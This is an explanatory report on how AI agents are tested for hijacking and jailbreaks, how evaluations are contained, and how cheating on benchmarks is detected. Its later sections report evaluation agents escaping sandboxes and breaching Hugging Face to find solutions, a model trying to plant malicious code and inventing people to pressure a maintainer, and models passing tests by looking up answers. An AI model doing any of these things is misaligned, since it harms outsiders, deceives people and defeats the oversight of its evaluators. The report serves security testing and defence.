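If an office worker asks an agent to summarise her unread email, a stranger can try to hijack the agent by sending her a message with instructions in it, for example to send him her files. Agents are vulnerable to this because the scaffold usually combines trusted instructions and outside data into a single input, as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains. The model then has to work out which parts of the text to obey.

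In misuse, the attacker is the user. Developers can reduce misuse by training a model to refuse more requests, but this does much less against hijacking, because a hijacker often wants the model to do something ordinary, such as sending a file, that would be fine if the user had asked for it.

### Testing the public version

CAISI turns system-level safeguards off when it tests capability but leaves them on when it tests security. For its assessment of GLM-5.2, it ran the hijacking and misuse tests on the publicly available configurations of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. With the safeguards off, the tests would have measured only part of the protection an attacker has to get past.

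CAISI ran the open-weight models without adding any filters, because someone who downloads the weights gets none. It warns that the results might differ on a company's own service, so a buyer who plans to use that service should test it separately.

For an open-weight model, a misuse test gives only a lower bound on the harmful help users can get, because they can remove the model's refusals. A hijacking test is more informative, because the person running the agent is the potential victim and has no reason to weaken its defenses.

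### HijackEval

CAISI's private hijacking benchmark, HijackEval, puts an agent in a simulated workspace with invented emails, calendar events and documents. There are four malicious tasks and three places to hide an attack, which makes 12 combinations. The test with public attacks runs as follows:

1. CAISI collects 31 hijacking attacks from online sources.
2. For each model and each combination, it tries the attacks on a development set of scenarios and picks the one that works best.
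3. It runs that attack on a separate test set and reports the share of scenarios in which it hijacked the agent.

Choosing the best attack for each model imitates a real attacker, who would drop an attack that didn't work. Measuring the chosen attack on a separate set of scenarios keeps luck from inflating the result, as it does when evaluators tune prompts. Suppose all 31 attacks really succeed 10% of the time, and the testers try each one on 30 scenarios. The luckiest attack will typically succeed in six or seven of them, or 20% to 23%. On new scenarios, its success rate should fall to about 10%.

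CAISI also uses an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. It plots the success rate of the best attack so far against the number of candidates tried, to show how much searching an attacker would need to do. This test is narrower, covering only one malicious task and one hiding place. CAISI repeats the search five times because the results depend partly on luck. The two methods can give different impressions of a model. For example, no public attack hijacked GLM-5.2, but it was less resistant to the automated search than the American models were.

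### Scoring compliance and useful detail

To test for misuse, CAISI uses 30 requests about offensive hacking. Each states a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many hacking questions would otherwise be legitimate. CAISI sends the requests without a jailbreak and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks works best on that model. In describing this test, CAISI doesn't mention choosing the jailbreak on a separate set of requests, so some of the jailbreak's success could be luck.

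CAISI scores each answer in two ways. A grading model decides whether the answer fully complies with the request, and a marking scheme for each question counts the relevant keywords in the answer. Scoring compliance alone would count an attack as successful even if the model agreed to help but gave an answer too vague to use. CAISI found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

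Neither score measures whether the answer is correct, so a confident answer that uses the right words but gives the wrong instructions would do well on both. Attackers can also make a malicious request harder to recognise by leaving out its purpose. CAISI partly covers this with ten exploit-writing tasks that state no malicious purpose, counting how many messages the agent completes before the model refuses or a filter blocks it.

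Developers also test each other's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a newer Z.ai model, between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues published the paper for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai. The GLM-5.3 result is still convincing, because an attacker needs only one technique that works. The Claude result is weaker evidence, because simple techniques are the ones a developer is most likely to have prepared for.

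A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on a misuse test, but such refusals can hinder defenders. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that when Hugging Face was fighting off OpenAI's agents, it found that another American company's model had too many guardrails to be useful, so it switched to a Chinese open-weight model. Evaluators should therefore also send legitimate requests, including ones from defenders, and count how many the model refuses.

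### Why fixed attacks mislead

An early experiment shows how much a result can depend on the attacks used. In January 2025 CAISI, then called US AISI, published hijacking tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a public test framework from the university ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. The model was among the best at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks, and the strongest attack succeeded 11% of the time.

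CAISI's staff and testers from UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model using a random subset of the workspace tasks, and measured success on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Anyone who had seen only the 11% result would have badly underestimated what a determined attacker could do.

The testers developed the new attacks only for the workspace environment, but the attacks also worked in the other three. An attacker may therefore not need to know much about the system a victim uses.

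A developer can train a model to resist a fixed set of attacks without making it harder to attack in new ways. Old attacks are still useful for checking that a known weakness has not returned. To estimate what a real attacker could do, evaluators need to give people or software time to search for attacks on the model being tested.

The average success rate can also mislead, because two models could have the same average even if one failed mostly on tasks involving harmless emails and the other on tasks involving malicious programs. Across five malicious tasks that CAISI examined separately, the average attack success rate was 57%. The agent often downloaded and ran a malicious program, which could give the attacker control of the user's computer. It was much less likely to complete a longer task that involved stealing files, deleting them and demanding a ransom.

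### A competition with 13 models

Evaluators can get fresh attacks by offering prizes for them. In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a hijacking competition with a $40,000 prize fund, working with UK AISI, CAISI and several developers on the design and analysis. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models.

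The 41 scenarios covered agents that use office and shopping tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In each, the participant controlled one piece of outside data, such as an email or a web page. An attack usually succeeded only if the agent took a specific harmful action and left no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, the attack had to make the agent mark an email about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Software checked the action, and a language model judged whether the answer concealed it.

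Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and Dziemian and colleagues counted these private tries as attempts. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

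The concealment rule also lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have taken the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but to have hidden it well enough to count in only about half of those. A bank whose agent transferred money to a thief would consider that a failure whether or not the agent hid the transfer.

Participants had some advantages over real attackers, because they could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. But they could not adapt an attack within a conversation as the agent responded. Most of the models also ran with reasoning switched off, although customers often use it. The rates are therefore better for comparing models under the same conditions than for predicting how often attacks will succeed in everyday use.

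After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others, but none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, succeeded on Opus 4.5. A test suite built from attacks on less resistant models would therefore make a more resistant one look almost invulnerable. Evaluators who need to reuse old attacks should take them from the most resistant models they can find.

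One family of nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 scenarios. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit common weaknesses in how models follow instructions. If so, switching models after an attack would give a buyer little protection, and the buyer would also need safeguards outside the model, such as limits on what the agent can do without approval.

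More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack, so a capability score cannot replace a security test. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on the GPQA science questions was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. UK AISI found a similarly weak relationship in data from another Gray Swan competition, where capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

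All 13 models are now old. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times with new scenarios, most recently in August 2026, according to Reflection.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

As with network attacks, a low success rate per attempt can still be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table also shows the lowest and highest rates from the competition:

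| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are rarely this simple. In the early hijacking experiment, CAISI repeated each attack 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. With a 57% chance on every try, practically every attack would have succeeded at least once. Some tasks must have been much harder than average, and repetition helped little with those.

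The competition shows the same pattern. Participants attacked Opus 4.5 about 12,000 times, an average of about 320 attacks for each of the 37 scenarios in the final results. If every attack had a 0.5% chance of success, they should have beaten the model in about 30 scenarios, but they beat it in 13. The attacks were not spread evenly across scenarios, but Opus 4.5 was probably also much weaker in some scenarios than in others. Evaluators should therefore repeat the attacks and report the result for each scenario, because estimates based on the average success rate can be far off.

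A developer can close the account of a user who keeps trying jailbreaks. But a hijacker can send one email to each of 10,000 people. If 0.5% of these attempts succeeded, the hijacker would take over about 50 agents, and no one would receive more than one of the emails.

Repeated attempts also make a test with no successes less reassuring. In the earlier example of the unskilled intruder, the safeguards passed if none of 50 volunteers got past them. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, so if 1,000 people tried the public version, as many as 70 might succeed.

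### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which are now several generations old, shows why a comparison needs absolute rates. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

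"12 times more likely" could mean rates of 60% and 5%, or 0.12% and 0.01%. Two news reports give absolute rates for individual hijacking tasks. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that R1 tried to send login codes to the attacker in 37% of tests. *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* (Daily Security Review) reports a 48% rate for phishing emails from V3.1, another DeepSeek model.

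| Test | DeepSeek model | American comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tries to send out login codes | 37% | 4% |
| Agent writes phishing emails | 48% | 0% for the leading model |
| Model responds to malicious requests under a jailbreak | 94% | 8% |

The gap is large in every row, so the ratio did not make a trivial difference look large. But the gap does not show whether the American models were safe enough. At a 4% success rate per attempt, an attacker with 25 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one login code.

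In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes models without refusals, calls CAISI's evaluation a political hit piece. Hartford objects that CAISI left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral, so readers can't tell whether the weakness is specific to DeepSeek. This objection is only partly fair, because CAISI did include OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, although one such model allows only a limited comparison.

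A similar objection applies to the American side, which consisted entirely of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the later hijacking competition, those two companies' models were notably more robust than most others, and the most vulnerable model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also American. CAISI's results therefore support conclusions about DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not about Chinese and American models in general.

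Hartford also points out that outsiders cannot reproduce results from private benchmarks. This is a drawback, although secrecy also keeps the attacks out of training data and away from attackers. CAISI could reduce the problem by letting an outside body check the private tests. CAISI has already published its improvements to AgentDojo.

The complaint about politics has some basis. NIST's announcement quotes Commerce Secretary Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes a more careful statement from CAISI itself, which said that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and that the report does not assert that any model is better than another.

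Hartford is right that the evaluation found no evidence of spyware or backdoors in DeepSeek's weights. Being easy to hijack is a different fault from containing spyware or a backdoor, because the danger comes from whoever writes a malicious email rather than from the developer. Hartford accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak and attributes this to lower spending on safety training.

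### How long an expert needs

UK AISI also measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. The experts jailbroke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. They needed more than seven hours for the second and had to invent a new jailbreak.

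The finished jailbreaks worked about equally well, so success rates alone would not have distinguished the two systems. The time needed to find a jailbreak is also easier to compare with a threat model. An attacker with no experience and one free evening would probably fail against the second system, but might well find the public jailbreak for the first.

This measure depends on who the experts are and how lucky they get. It also covers only the effort of finding a jailbreak, not of using one. If the finder posts it online, thousands of people can copy it within minutes and use it until the developer blocks it. Developers therefore also need to find and block new jailbreaks quickly, and a test before release does not measure how quickly they can do this.

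UK AISI's trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. Some recent systems could be broken with basic public jailbreaks, while others took many hours of expert work. Some developers had concentrated their defences on biology, and even within one model it was often much easier to find jailbreaks for other kinds of request. A good result for biology is therefore weak evidence of how the same model handles requests about hacking.

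### What developers fixed

Government testing has led to specific fixes. In 2025 CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI's researchers combined the flaws with a hijacking technique and took over another user's agent about half the time. An attacker could then have impersonated that user on websites the user had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws after CAISI reported them, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025).

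This attack also needed flaws in the software around the model, so sending malicious text to the model alone would not have revealed it. Evaluators who want to know whether a product is secure therefore have to test the whole product, including its login system and the computer it controls.

Access to internal systems helps testers find weaknesses. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without guardrails and details of its internal policies. Real attackers rarely have this much access, so a jailbreak found this way may overstate the immediate danger. But this testing can reveal a weakness before an outsider finds it by trial and error.

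Government testers found a universal jailbreak that evaded standard detection at Anthropic. The company restructured its whole safeguard architecture instead of patching that one weakness. A patch is quicker, but a slightly different attack may get around it. After either repair, testers need to search for new attacks, because repeating the old one shows only whether the developer has blocked it.

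## Containing models while they are tested

A capability test can cause real harm to outsiders. Evaluators give a strong model hacking tools, switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse, and tell it to break into something. The model may then attack a system outside the test, as happened at both OpenAI and UK AISI in July 2026.

### Realism against containment

Evaluators usually run an agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits the files, machines and networks the agent can reach. A stricter sandbox makes accidents less likely but the test less realistic. A human attacker can read documentation, download tools and practise on real software, so an agent that can't do these things may score lower than it would if an attacker were using it. An agent with open internet access can do them all, but it can also reach strangers' computers or look up the test answers.

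As a compromise, evaluators can copy the software and web pages an agent needs into the sandbox, or allow connections to only a few sites. They then have to guess what the agent will need, and each service they add gives the agent something else to attack.

Good elicitation makes the conflict worse, because the large token budgets that give the best estimate of a model's ability also give it more time to look for a way out of the sandbox. OpenAI found that the longer its agents worked on a hacking task, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox.

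Sandboxes can reveal more to the model being tested than their builders intend. In April 2026 UK AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. A model that can work out who is running it may also realise that it is being tested.

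A month earlier, UK AISI had introduced SandboxEscapeBench, the first benchmark to test systematically whether agents can break out of sandboxes. It would make sense to run a test like this before a hacking evaluation, because it measures the ability to escape, which the evaluation's containment has to withstand.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit software flaws. The agents used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that both models refused requests less often than usual. They ran without the filters, standing instructions and automatic reviews of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. The sandbox had no direct internet connection.

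On 8 July the agents got around the network controls. They were trying to cheat on their tasks and reasoned that Hugging Face might host solutions. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level control of some of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on four other services. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign of changes to public models or datasets, but had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace its credentials.

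Hugging Face discovered the breach first and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July, despite weeks of warnings. In May, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

After the breach, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, shut down the research model and put several independent layers of network control around high-risk work. It also extended automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning to the training and evaluation of its frontier models. Staff are expected to pause a run if this monitoring raises a serious alert that they cannot show to be false within 30 minutes. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is weak evidence that it would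 catch another breach, because OpenAI revised the monitoring after studying what these agents had done.

### The attack on an open-source project

UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. The agents could therefore reach outsiders without escaping the sandbox.

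UK AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases the outcome depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

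UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the actions began, and the institute ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. It had general security monitoring but no system built for monitoring this evaluation as it ran.

It now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default. It is also adding finer network controls to its ranges, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. On 1 October it reported on the changes made so far and the remaining work.

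The institute had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. Clear limits are easy to add to a prompt, but evaluators still need a working sandbox because an agent may ignore those limits.

### Ten practices for incidents

In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, lists them under five headings:

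| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Make the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitoring systems. |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence. 6. Limit the damage and stop the unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Check and improve the containment before restarting any agents. |
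| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Hijacking does not count, because a hijacked agent is following an attacker's instructions. An incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation, so by this definition OpenAI had already had control incidents in May and June. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident but did not.

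The seventh practice addresses a mistake OpenAI made in July. On 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline. It fixed the flaw it knew about and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, but the agents found another flaw and were back on the internet on 8 July.

### Offline training and a faster halt

The sixth practice, stopping unwanted activity, can be difficult even after monitoring detects the activity. In September another OpenAI model reached the internet, this time during training. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. According to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), the security upgrades that followed the Hugging Face breach had not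 been enough, and OpenAI paused training for a second time.

OpenAI then built offline environments for training and evaluating its frontier models, and had its strongest models attack the environments' boundaries. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet among the findings. Discovering such flaws in a planned attack is much better than discovering them in an incident, but they show that an environment designed to be offline may still have a path to the internet.

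In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for each stage from research to public release. Frontier training now has no live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* adds that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it, ideally in a safety case (a structured argument based on evidence).

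The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order to stop. Under the targets OpenAI set in August, staff might wait 30 minutes for a notification and take another 30 to decide, so a run could continue for an hour before the order came. The faster halt would have helped in September, when OpenAI knew about the breach but failed to stop the model, but not on 27 June, when the staff on call saw no need to stop.

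Offline tests cannot measure how well an agent uses live websites, so evaluators need a separate test of that skill or have to treat the offline score as a lower bound.

### Secret questions and unreleased models

Evaluators also have to protect the test itself. The agents that breached Hugging Face were looking for answers and downloaded a private dataset belonging to CyberGym, another hacking benchmark.

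Secrecy is harder still when the evaluator and the developer do not fully trust each other. A developer may not want to give an outsider the weights of an unreleased model, because a copy could leak. An evaluator may not want to give the developer its questions, because the developer could train on them, even by accident. Yet the test cannot run unless the model receives the questions. Each arrangement puts a different party at risk:

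| Arrangement | Main risk to the developer | Main risk to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator runs the weights on its own computers | Someone steals or copies the weights | Mistakes in running an unfamiliar model |
| The evaluator sends questions to the developer's service | The evaluator keeps the model's answers | The developer records the questions |
| A third party holds both | The third party leaks the weights | The third party leaks the questions |

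Special hardware could reduce the need for the developer and the evaluator to trust each other. Some processors can keep data encrypted in memory and prove which program they are running. The developer would load encrypted weights and the evaluator encrypted questions. Both would check the program beforehand, and it would release only the results they had agreed on. They would still have to trust the hardware's maker and hope that the program had no flaws.

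NIST says CAISI has signed a collaborative research and development agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit known for software that lets people analyse data without receiving a copy of it. A similar approach could let CAISI test a model without obtaining its weights or revealing the questions. That would be especially useful for the classified hacking benchmark that President Trump ordered in June 2026, since officials can hardly send classified questions to a company's ordinary servers. But the parties probably still have work to do, since this is a research agreement, and it doesn't show that a method works on the largest models.

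Too much secrecy would also make an evaluation less safe. Someone has to read the records of what an agent did to find out whether it cheated or attacked an outsider. If the protected system released only a score, an incident like UK AISI's could go unnoticed. The parties therefore need to agree in advance who may read the records, what the monitoring software looks for and who can stop a run.

### Separating the model from the set-up

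Breaking into a real company is stronger evidence of an agent's hacking ability than completing a cyber range, a simulated network used for testing. Nobody had planted a route through Hugging Face's systems, and its security staff were defending them. But one breach does not give a success rate, and this one involved many agents that worked for several days with large budgets and shared what they found. Officials who prepare defences should assume that a group of agents can do this, but they cannot tell from this case how often a single agent would succeed.

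It is harder to judge whether a model would do such things in ordinary use, because the set-up encouraged them. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some may have been impossible. These 198 tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Evaluators need hard tasks to find the limit of a model's ability, but they should check that each has a legitimate solution.

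In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the standing instructions and scaffold of its coding product could cut agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the original level. That is reassuring for people who use the product as sold, but less so for customers who build their own scaffold. Even a very low rate would produce some bad runs across millions of runs.

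The set-up explains only part of what happened. OpenAI's review found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for probing its environment, and that such probing became more common during one training run. A better sandbox does not remove a tendency learned in training.

UK AISI's figures also suggest a difference between models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. The nine runs do not give a reliable rate for Mythos 5, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. But Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions in some runs with correct instructions.

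Mythos 5 may also have believed its targets were fictional. UK AISI found mixed evidence on whether the agent knew it was acting in the real world. If the agent thought the scenario was fictional, the attack is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real. In October, UK AISI published a further study of why the agent had attacked the project.

A decision-maker should therefore ask the evaluator to rerun the test in a secure copy of the environment, changing one thing at a time: making the tasks solvable, setting clear limits, turning on the public safeguards, or using a different model. If the behaviour stops once the tasks are solvable, the evaluator mainly needs to repair the test. If it continues with the public safeguards on, the developer has a reason to delay release.

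Faulty containment needs fixing whatever the results of these tests. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage, so withholding it from the public would not have protected Hugging Face.

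## Checking for leaked answers, cheating and behaviour that changes under test

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for solutions to their own test. If the agents had found them and nobody had noticed, OpenAI would have credited its models with skills they may not have. Evaluators therefore need to check how a model got its score before they accept it. Some faults in a test make a model look more dangerous than it is, others make it look safer, and a single test can have both kinds.

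### Answers in the training data

Developers train models on text from the internet, which can include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. This contamination lets a model recall an answer instead of working it out. It usually raises scores, and it distorts comparisons if one model's training data included more of the answers than another's.

A contaminated model may reproduce details of the official answer that aren't in the question. It may also do better on old questions than on equally hard ones written after its training ended, or score much lower on a private test of the same skill.

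Evaluators can avoid the problem by writing new questions, keeping them private, or both. A new public test stays out of training data only until developers collect data for their next models. A private test lasts longer, but outsiders can't check it for mistakes. Keeping only the answers private also reduces the risk, according to the international network's guide, and would let outsiders inspect the questions.

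SWE-bench Verified shows how a public test can become less reliable over time. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets a project's code and a description of the problem, and software tests check its fix. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, and it became a standard measure for new models. But the projects had published their own fixes, so the answers were online from the start. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that models had trained on some of the solutions and recommended a different benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

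CAISI wrote PortBench, the program-translation test described earlier, and has not published it. Its July 2026 results for GLM-5.2 allow a comparison of the two tests:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |

GLM-5.2 is about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. CAISI replied that GLM-5.2 scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own uncontaminated test.

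This looks like contamination, but the table doesn't prove it. PortBench is harder than SWE-bench Verified for every model, and gaps in percentage points tend to grow as scores move away from 100%. Comparing odds instead roughly allows for this. GPT-5.5's odds of passing are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and 5 times on the private one, which fits the suspicion that GLM-5.2's public score is inflated. But Opus 4.8's odds are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. Either Opus 4.8 benefited from contamination about as much as GLM-5.2 did, or GPT-5.5 is very good at translating programs.

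A better test for contamination would use new problems of the same kind, taken from the same 12 projects after the models' training ended. If a model did much worse on those than on equally hard old ones, contamination would be the most likely explanation. PortBench gives a better estimate of what a model can do with unfamiliar work, but it can't show how much of a SWE-bench score came from memory.

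### Faulty tasks and tests

OpenAI also found that at least 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited had tests that rejected correct solutions. It audited 27.6% of the tasks, so even if all the unaudited tasks were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

Such a fault can arise when a test checks for something the task description leaves out, such as the exact wording of an error message. A model that writes a good fix of its own then fails, while a contaminated model that remembers the original fix passes. With this many faulty tasks, it is hard for a model to score near 90% without passing some of them by luck or from memory.

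Tasks made impossible by a mistake in the set-up lower the score and can push an agent towards cheating, as ExploitGym's unsolved tasks seem to have done. UK AISI misconfigured one hacking task so that no model could solve it. The model it was testing ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems, and set off a security alert. Evaluators can prevent most such cases by having a person or a script complete every task before any model attempts it.

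Transcripts, the records of test runs, reveal other faults that lower scores. UK AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its agent tests and found refusals and faulty tool use.

Tests can also be too easy to pass. METR (2026) asked maintainers of three of the 12 SWE-bench projects to review fixes written by AI models, with the original human fixes for comparison. The maintainers would have rejected many of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The review covered 95 of the 500 problems and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't show how often maintainers would reject fixes from current models.

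### Models as graders

A language model that grades open-ended answers may favour long ones or miss errors in a field where it is weak. The international network's guide therefore advises evaluators to check graders for bias as well as for agreement with people.

Small grading errors matter most when the behaviour being measured is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain sabotage. A grader catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it flags 18 real cases and 49 false ones. The reported rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. Evaluators who know the grader's error rates can correct for them:

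true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

where f is the share of harmless transcripts that the grader flags and s is the share of real cases that it catches. In the example this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 2%.

UK AISI met this problem when it tested whether four models would sabotage research on AI safety. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the grading model flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. People then reviewed a subset of the flagged runs and found that every run they checked was a false alarm, usually because the tested model had a reasonable justification for doing less than it could.

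Evaluators who review only flagged runs cannot see what the grader missed. To find out, they need to read a random sample of unflagged runs, or give the grader known cases and count how many it catches. UK AISI used known cases to test the monitor it uses to detect cheating. Souly and colleagues couldn't do the same with real sabotage because they had found none.

### Cheating during the test

A model can also cheat during the test. Agents are especially able to do this because their tools let them search the internet for the answer, inspect the test's files or trick the grading software.

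CAISI used a language model to search its old transcripts for cheating and had people confirm the successful cases. The transcripts came from three benchmarks. Cybench is a public set of hacking puzzles from past competitions, many of which have solutions online. CVE-Bench asks agents to attack a server through a known software flaw. The third was SWE-bench Verified. In its December 2025 write-up, CAISI gives these counts:

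| How the model passed | Benchmark | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Found a published solution online | Cybench (40 tasks) | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 |
| Looked up a newer version of the code | SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | o3: 2 |
| Satisfied the tests without a real fix | SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | o4-mini: 5 |

On CVE-Bench, five models passed some of the 15 tasks without using the intended flaw. In one case, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a flaw that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent random data until the server stopped responding, and the grading software counted this as a success. The run showed that GPT-4o could overload an unprotected server, which takes little skill, but not that it could exploit the flaw. The score therefore had poor validity, meaning it didn't measure what it was supposed to.

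Five cases of cheating in 498 tasks raise a score by only one percentage point. On a suite of 40 tasks, three cases could raise it by 7.5 points if the model had one attempt at each task. CAISI ran some models more often than others, so the counts don't show which model cheats most. They are also minimums, because the search may have missed some cases.

A shortcut should count as cheating if it would not exist outside the test. A real attacker can read documentation and download tools, but has no published walkthrough for breaking into a particular company's network. If a model passes a test by finding a walkthrough for it, the pass is very weak evidence that the model could carry out a real attack.

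### How much cheating changes a score

A later study found far more cheating on Cybench. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 23 Cybench tasks, with web search available and no instructions about cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the tasks without any sign of cheating. All but one model cheated at least once. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, two of them without any sign of cheating.

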